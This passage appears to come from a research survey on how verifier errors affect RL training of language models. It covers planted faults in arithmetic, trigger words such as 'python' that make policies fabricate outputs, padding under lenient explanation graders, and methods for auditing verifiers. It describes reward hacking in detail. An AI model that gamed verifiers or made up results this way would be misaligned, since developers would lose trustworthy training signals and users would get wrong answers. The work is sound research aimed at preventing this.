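If the errors are random, a developer can correct for them. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a small labelled set and uses them to adjust the training signal, provided J is above zero. The correction assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. That assumption fails if a certain word or format makes the verifier more likely to err.

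### One planted fault

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (May 2026), Egashira, Vero and colleagues tested such faults on arithmetic. They trained two policies to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program can compute the exact answer, they had a perfect verifier and could track real accuracy alongside the reward. In each training run, they introduced one fault into the verifier. At the start, both policies got about a fifth of the sums right.

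The table gives pass@1, the share of sums that the trained policy got right on a single attempt.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
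| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues say that random errors, and the fault that rejected a common format, only delayed learning. That understates the harm to OLMo, since rejecting half of its right answers at random lowered its accuracy by 13.5 points. When the verifier accepted near misses or rewarded "Certainly", accuracy rose but stalled well below the level it reached with a perfect verifier. When it rewarded "python", accuracy collapsed.

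With near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, which left GRPO with almost no score differences to learn from. J had also fallen to about 0, so the formula correctly predicts a stall.

The formula can't predict the collapse. The "python" verifier never rejects a right answer, so J is 1 minus the false positive rate and can't go below zero, yet the policy lost nearly all of its ability. Rad and colleagues' simplest model treats all wrong answers alike, so it can't account for a verifier that favours one kind of wrong answer.

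Policies avoided false negatives more easily, by changing whatever caused them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and it also improved. A policy can't avoid rejection this way if the verifier rejects every answer in a subject, because it then gets no useful signal there.

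### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

When the injected error involved the word "Certainly", the policy opened with it and then mostly did the sum correctly. When the error involved "python", the policy wrote a short program and made up the output, in one example giving −33.05 for a sum that comes to 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the answers containing it. In a group with two right and two wrong answers, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = +0.33, while one that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.33.

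The other factor is how often the trigger appears before training. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of 51 short phrases, with the verifier accepting any answer that contained the phrase. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
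| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that tend to appear with right answers spread as the policy improves, even if they start out fairly rare, and training then stalls. For phrases that tend to appear with wrong answers, how common they are at the start matters much more. "Reason step by" was common enough to earn rewards early, and the policy came to repeat its instructions without answering. "Let me verify" was less than half as common, and it faded as the policy learned to earn rewards by getting the sums right.

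The damage therefore depends on the policy as well as the verifier. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the same fault had almost no effect on it. The verifier's error rate also predicted the damage poorly. When the researchers narrowed the near-miss rule to accept errors on only one side of the right answer, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

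A trigger that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When "python" earned a reward in 80% of cases, training was slow but did not fully collapse. The policies did not exploit the trigger at 50%. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earns 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earns 1.

Using the perfect verifier occasionally also helped. Using it on one step in ten was enough that runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

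The three outcomes recurred in repeated runs and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but they come from one simple task with hand-made faults. Conditional advantage is also hard to use as a warning, because measuring it requires a developer to suspect the right phrase and have reliable verdicts.

### Errors that a policy can trigger

Gupta and Joshi use this distinction to reconcile the two sets of results. They conclude from the 58 studies that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly just slow a policy's learning because it can't trigger them on demand, whereas it can always write "Certainly" to trigger an error tied to that word.

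Real verifiers fit the same pattern. In one cited study, a judge tended to approve answers that began like a piece of reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied program tests that let some wrong programs through. These tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points but hardly changed accuracy on new problems, and the false positives didn't grow over 800 training steps. Repairing the tests made the measurements accurate but added little ability.

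This conclusion rests on a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several of the main results come from a single run.

A measured error rate may also go out of date during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier without an answer key caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its false positive rate was therefore 32% for the weak model and 83% for the strong one. At 83%, J is positive only if the verifier rejects fewer than 17% of right answers. In the same study, the verifier rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of questions and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Better policies probably make mistakes that are harder to see. This evidence comes from comparing different models rather than following one through training, and Gupta and Joshi call the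 effect only a hypothesis for verifiers that have an answer key.

### How hacking grows

Reward hacking means that a policy's measured reward rises while its performance on the intended task stalls or falls. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, a paper from September, worked out when accepted errors grow as a share of all accepted answers. If q is that share, it grows when

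leakage + q × bias > 0

Bias measures how much the changes that make accepted errors more likely differ from those that make right answers more likely, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if learning to prefer right answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over right answers. If leakage is negative, it counteracts the growth of accepted errors. Because the bias is multiplied by q, the share of accepted errors, that share tends to grow faster as it gets larger. In a simple simulation, correctness improved when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

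Training records alone can't show when a verifier has wrongly accepted an answer, because it records a 1 just as it would for a right answer. Somebody has to check some of the accepted answers independently. The researchers demonstrated this with a small language model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were right. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to discourage the errors they found, 95.2% were correct.

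The hint made the shortcut easy to find, and Moya and colleagues had already trained the model on examples of using it. Their theory also assumes that the verifier never changes or rejects a right answer. The need for outside information extends beyond this setup, though, because a longer record from the same verifier would contain the same mistakes.

### How hacking spreads from one question to another

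In *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026), Li, Pandey and Chen examined whether an error on one question affects the others. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication questions with two-digit answers. For each question, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They kept the false positive rate fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each question, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer for all 64 questions, the share rose to 16.0%, and true accuracy ended at 84.0%.

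Suppose the verifier accepts "07" as an answer only for 6 × 8. Whenever the model tries "07" on another question, the verifier rejects it. Because the same weights produce all the answers, those rejections also make "07" less likely for 6 × 8. If the verifier accepts "07" for every question, there are no rejections to make it less likely. When the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, sharing a wrong answer across questions no longer had an effect.

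The 16.0% is an average of ten runs with very different results, and in the median run hacking fell slightly. At the next higher learning rate, hacking of the shared answer rose sharply in all ten runs, while hacking of answers accepted on only one question still fell. At the highest learning rates, hacking of those answers rose too. The finding that shared errors are worse than scattered ones is therefore better supported than any claim about whether training will increase hacking.

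Knowing whether a verifier's errors are shared or scattered can help in deciding which to repair. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Removing the shared wrong answer left accuracy up to 38 points higher than removing the scattered ones, although the verifier's own reward was at least 0.97 in both cases. They suggest that Zhang's faulty tests may have done so little harm because each affected only one task, but they have not tested this on full-sized language models.

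### From final answers to steps

All these experiments graded finished answers or programs. J can be calculated for steps too, but it changes when a grader combines its step verdicts into one verdict on the whole solution. Suppose a grader makes random errors, rejecting 5% of sound steps and accepting 30% of bad ones. J for each step is then 0.65. If a ten-step solution passes only when every step does, a sound solution passes 60% of the time (0.95^10) and one with a single bad step passes 19% of the time (0.95^9 × 0.3), so J for the whole solution is 0.41. Random errors in step verdicts could therefore slow training more than their rate suggests, especially for long solutions.

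Errors that a policy can trigger are probably a bigger danger with step grading, because the policy words and divides its own steps. Any solution can restate the question, so a grader that overrates restatements can make the same mistake on every problem. The policy that answered everything with one empty sentence triggered this kind of error in Qwen's step grader.

The same reasoning applies to the claim that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong. A grader trained on so many labels can average out many random mistakes, but it will learn any mistake the labellers made consistently.

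Error rates measured on final answers also miss bad reasoning that ends in a right answer. In *Cliff* (2026), a teacher model's judgments of the reasoning agreed with a check of the final answer 85% to 90% of the time. In some of the disagreements, the teacher rejected the reasoning but the answer passed the check. The teacher can be wrong too, so measuring such errors properly requires a task where the correct verdict on the reasoning is known exactly.

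## Training against an exact standard for reasons

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues built such a task from access rules. A program applies a fixed list of rules to decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as sending an email. A language model then receives the situation, the rules and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining why the program allowed or blocked the action.

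A situation has ten features, including the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains passwords. Each feature has only a few values, so there are 124,416 situations, few enough for a computer to apply the rules to every one. The researchers can therefore compute which features mattered to a decision without asking a person or a model.

### Minimal sufficient reasons

A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision, whatever the other features are. It is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it would also be sufficient. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, introduced the idea under another name. In their example, a program admits a university applicant who has work experience and good grades, has passed the entrance exam and is applying for the first time. That decision has three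 minimal sufficient reasons:

- work experience and good grades
- work experience, the exam and a first application
- good grades, the exam and a first application

An explanation could correctly cite any of them. Arunkumar and colleagues score an explanation by the features it cites, which a simple program finds by looking for set phrases:

precision = cited features that belong to any minimal reason / all cited features

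recall = the share of a minimal reason that the explanation cites, using the reason it covers best

score = F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall

The exact reward is this score, minus penalties for running too long or stating the wrong decision.

One explanation from late in a training run cites eight features of a blocked email, including the sender's role as an intern, the lack of authentication, the public web address and two earlier violations. Only three of the eight determined the decision. If those three are the only minimal reason, precision is 3/8 = 0.375, recall is 1, and the score is about 0.55. The table compares this padded explanation with two others for the same decision.

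| Features cited | Exact score | Sufficiency check | Recall only | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that decide | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Those three and five others | 0.55 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 0.80 | Below 1 | 0.67 | 1 |

The sufficiency check measures how far the cited features guarantee the decision. Adding features can't undo a guarantee, so the check doesn't penalize padding. Likewise, a fact-checker who asks only whether the evidence settles a claim won't penalize surplus evidence.

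### Seven faulty verifiers

The researchers made seven worse verifiers, each with one fault.

| Verifier | Fault |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited set guarantees the decision |
| Recall only | Measures how much of a minimal reason appears and ignores everything else |
| Random noise | Misreads whether the text cites each feature, with a probability of 5%, 15% or 30% |
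| Coarse categories | Can't tell related features apart, such as three kinds of sensitive content |
| Outdated rules | Works out decisions and reasons with one rule missing |
| Model judge | Relies on Claude Haiku, a small language model, to identify the cited features |

The model judge has a much easier task than most judges of this kind because it only has to identify which features the text mentions. The exact method determines which of those features are relevant.

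### Auditing a verifier before training

Before training any policy, the researchers tested verifiers on explanations they had generated for 60 situations. Some explanations were faithful. Others cited half of a minimal reason, every feature, only irrelevant features, or nothing. The rest stated the wrong decision.

Their main measure is selection error, the chance that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, with a tie counting as half an error. The three explanations in the earlier table make three pairs. The sufficiency check ties the first and second explanations, correctly ranks the first above the third, and wrongly ranks the second, which is padded, above the third, which cites two features. Its selection error is (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5. Outcome-only grading ties all three pairs, so its selection error is also 0.5.

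On the researchers' wider set, outcome-only grading had a selection error of 0.504 and the sufficiency check had one of 0.208. The sufficiency check does better there because it catches explanations that cite too little. Selection error therefore depends on both the verifier and which explanations the auditor includes.

Removing one important rule changed the decision in 10.11% of all situations (about 12,600), yet this verifier's selection error was only 0.042. An auditor with only the outdated rules could not have found the changed decisions.

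The audit also records whether a verifier's scores are too high or too low on average. Arunkumar and colleagues call a verifier optimistic if its scores are too high and pessimistic if they are too low.

### What the policies learned

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that had first learned to imitate example explanations. It scored 0.731 on 96 situations from rule sets it never trained on. The researchers then trained copies for 150 steps with a method that, like GRPO, compares each score with the others in its group. The selection errors below come from a second audit, which used the same kind of rule sets as training. Where two final scores are listed, they come from two runs.

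| Verifier in training | Selection error | Average tendency | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | Optimistic | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | Pessimistic | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | Pessimistic | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | Pessimistic | 0.641 |
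| Coarse categories | 0.036 | Optimistic | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | 0.066 | Pessimistic | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | 0.090 | Pessimistic | 0.865 |

The exact reward raised the average score to 0.871, so the policy could learn to cite the right features. With the sufficiency check, the policy learned to pad its explanations with unnecessary features. At the end of the first run, its explanations of the test situations scored 0.940 on the check but only 0.667 on the exact standard. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. The explanations also got shorter, so a developer who tracked only their length would have missed the padding.

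Outcome-only grading failed for a different reason. The explanations in a group usually all stated the right decision and earned the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly found that variation in the rewards was a good predictor of learning, but accuracy alone might not be. Arunkumar and colleagues' prompt tells the model the decision, so this verifier checks little more than copying, yet they treat their result as a warning about outcome rewards in general. A policy that often gets its answers wrong would receive a useful signal from an answer key for much longer.

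Noise made good explanations look worse. If an explanation cites exactly the three features that matter out of ten, a verifier with 15% noise misses 0.45 of those three on average and wrongly detects 1.05 irrelevant ones. With ten features to misread, it makes at least one mistake in 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85^10). This helps explain why the noise did more damage than in experiments that reversed roughly 15% of final verdicts.

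The verifiers with coarse categories or a missing rule did little harm because they usually ranked explanations correctly. An error that lowers every score in a group equally doesn't change the ranking. The missing rule may also have done little harm because the researchers removed one rule from each of many different rule sets. A grader that always used the same outdated guideline would repeat the same mistake, and a policy could learn it.

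The model judge was harmless in its single run, but it was not consistently "optimistic" or "pessimistic". It scored the audit's prepared explanations slightly too low, but at the start of training it scored the policy's own explanations too high, averaging 0.884 against an exact score of 0.731. The direction of a verifier's error can therefore depend on whose writing it grades.

### How much damage, and why

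Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final score under the exact reward minus the final score under a faulty verifier. In the first sufficiency run, damage was 0.204, of which 0.140 was improvement the policy missed and 0.064 was a fall from its starting score. Under outcome-only grading, the fall was 0.017, within the margin of error, so that policy mainly failed to improve.

They also fitted a formula to the results:

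damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produced an update

The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so the researchers advise developers to prefer a pessimistic verifier if they must choose. In these runs, that advice depends heavily on the formula's last term. The sufficiency check and 15% noise had similar selection errors and did almost the same damage, averaging 0.218 and 0.208, so a developer who cares about the finished policy would have had little reason to prefer the noise. The sufficiency check counts as more harmful in the formula because it produced updates in only 55% to 66% of the steps, while the noise produced one in every step.

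A second implementation of the experiment supports the advice better. It used different training software and two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini, in eight configurations. The sufficiency check did damage in all ten runs, and in seven of them the damage was more than twice its standard error. In the closest match to the original setup, the damage was 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs with the sufficiency check and 0.122 with the recall-only verifier, compared with 0.018 and 0.012 with 15% noise.

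The size of the damage did not replicate. For the sufficiency check, it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and in one run the researchers measured 0.084 where the original formula had predicted 0.311. None of the explanations they had registered in advance, including the number of trainable parameters and the model's numerical precision, accounted for the difference. Part of it is arithmetic, because policies trained on the exact reward also improved less. Across the Qwen runs, those policies ended at about 0.80 instead of 0.87, which accounts for roughly half of the gap between the two sets of results.

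The starting model also affected the outcome. Phi-3.5-mini showed almost no damage (0.017) after brief initial training but more (0.087) after longer initial training. A weak model may not be good enough at the task to exploit the verifier, so testing on one could make a faulty verifier look safe.

### The definition behind the exact score

The score is exact in that a computer applies the definition without error, but the researchers chose the definition. By their rule, a feature is relevant if it belongs to any minimal reason. An explanation of the university decision that cites all four facts would get full marks, because each fact appears in at least one of the three reasons. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) reserves the term "minimal sufficient reason" for the reasons with the fewest features. Under that definition, only work experience and good grades would count,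 and the same explanation would have a precision of 0.5 and a score of 0.67.

This leniency probably mattered when the researchers tested their policies on five real public rule sets. The policy that had learned to pad scored highest, at 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the policies trained on the exact reward and 0.728 for the untrained model. It cited nearly every feature, and about 70% of what it cited still counted as relevant. The differences in overall score are within the margin of error, but the test clearly did not penalize padding as the original test had.

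The definition also depends on which situations count as possible. Gorji and Rubin (2021), in *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints*, give the example of two drugs that doctors never prescribe together. The reason "the patient took drug A and did not take drug B" can then be shortened to "the patient took drug A", because the first fact guarantees the second. Arunkumar and colleagues count every combination of features as possible, including, in one of the real rule sets, software that has no resource limits but whose processor limit is too high.

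The score also does not depend on what an explanation says about the features it cites. *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features* (Ji and Darwiche, 2023) describes a patient whom a program classifies as at risk partly because of blood type A, although type B would have led to the same decision. "Blood type A or B" is a more informative reason than "blood type A", but a scorer that only checks for a mention of blood type would give both the same credit. One explanation from the noisy runs names two conflicting rules and contradicts itself about the decision. It cites seven features, three of them relevant, and the contradictions do not lower its exact score of 0.60, which is what the formula gives for those numbers if recall is 1.

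No human readers checked whether the definition matches what they want from an explanation. For example, a security officer might want to hear about a user's earlier violations even if the action would have been blocked anyway. The researchers also tested only one narrow task, trained no model with more than about 4 billion parameters, and tried several verifiers only once in the original setup. When they trained on real rule sets instead, the task was so easy that even the exact reward produced no update in 85 of 150 steps, and they did not count the result as a replication.

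### Auditing without an exact standard

A selection-error audit needs only pairs of answers whose correct order is known, not exact scores. A developer can often make these pairs by damaging a good answer. Tiwari and colleagues did something similar when they changed the numbers in questions that already had solutions. Adding ten trivial truths to a biography would show whether a factuality score rewards padding. The audit takes little work, but it covers only the faults that somebody thinks to insert.

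Ranking accuracy also counts errors that may never affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that a wrong reward has almost no effect if the policy is very unlikely to produce the answer that earns it. Some errors even help, because a low score for a mediocre answer can stop a policy from settling on it before finding a better one. When Shang and colleagues adjusted ranking accuracy for such effects, the adjusted measure usually predicted training results better, though sometimes still weakly. An audit should therefore include answers from the policy that the developer intends to train.

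Ranking those answers usually requires a stronger verifier. Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate verifiers with their panel of three leading models. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria in medicine and 19.8% in science, and wrongly rejected 6.8% and 4.4%. It erred toward giving credit in both subjects, but more so in science, where a larger share of the policy's new credits later proved incorrect. Two subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but the result fits the idea that it is worth measuring whether a verifier errs toward credit or rejection.

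A stronger verifier can be wrong too. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from an untrained model and looked for programs that passed the usual three or so tests per task but failed a larger set of about 105 tests. This audit predicted well which tasks would later have such programs rewarded (a rank correlation of 0.80). But when the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were reviewed, only about 48% were confirmed as wrong, so the larger set was not an exact standard either.

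The result also depends on how thoroughly the auditor searches. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models tried to write incorrect software fixes that would pass a task's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of 49 tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the first figure was a lower bound on the share of tasks whose tests accept incorrect fixes.

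Audits are hardest when a model explains its own decisions, because nobody can list its true reasons. *Truthful or Fabricated?* instead uses estimates of what caused the model's decision, and found that training on preferences can make the model's explanations less faithful. A developer could audit a verifier against such estimates, but any errors in them would carry over into the audit.

Stronger checks can also continue during training, as when Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests how to allocate a limited number of such checks on programming tasks, starting from a policy that cheated in about a quarter of its answers. Checking the groups with the fewest passing answers first cut cheating to almost zero within about ten steps, while checking groups in random order left it at 36% to 52%, even with about twice as many checks.

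The groups with the fewest passes matter because GRPO gives a false pass its largest advantage when no other answer in the group passes. Changing the false pass's score from 1 to 0 only removes that advantage, while changing it to −1 makes the advantage equally large but negative. In the experiment, checking these groups worked better than checking random ones only when false passes were scored −1.
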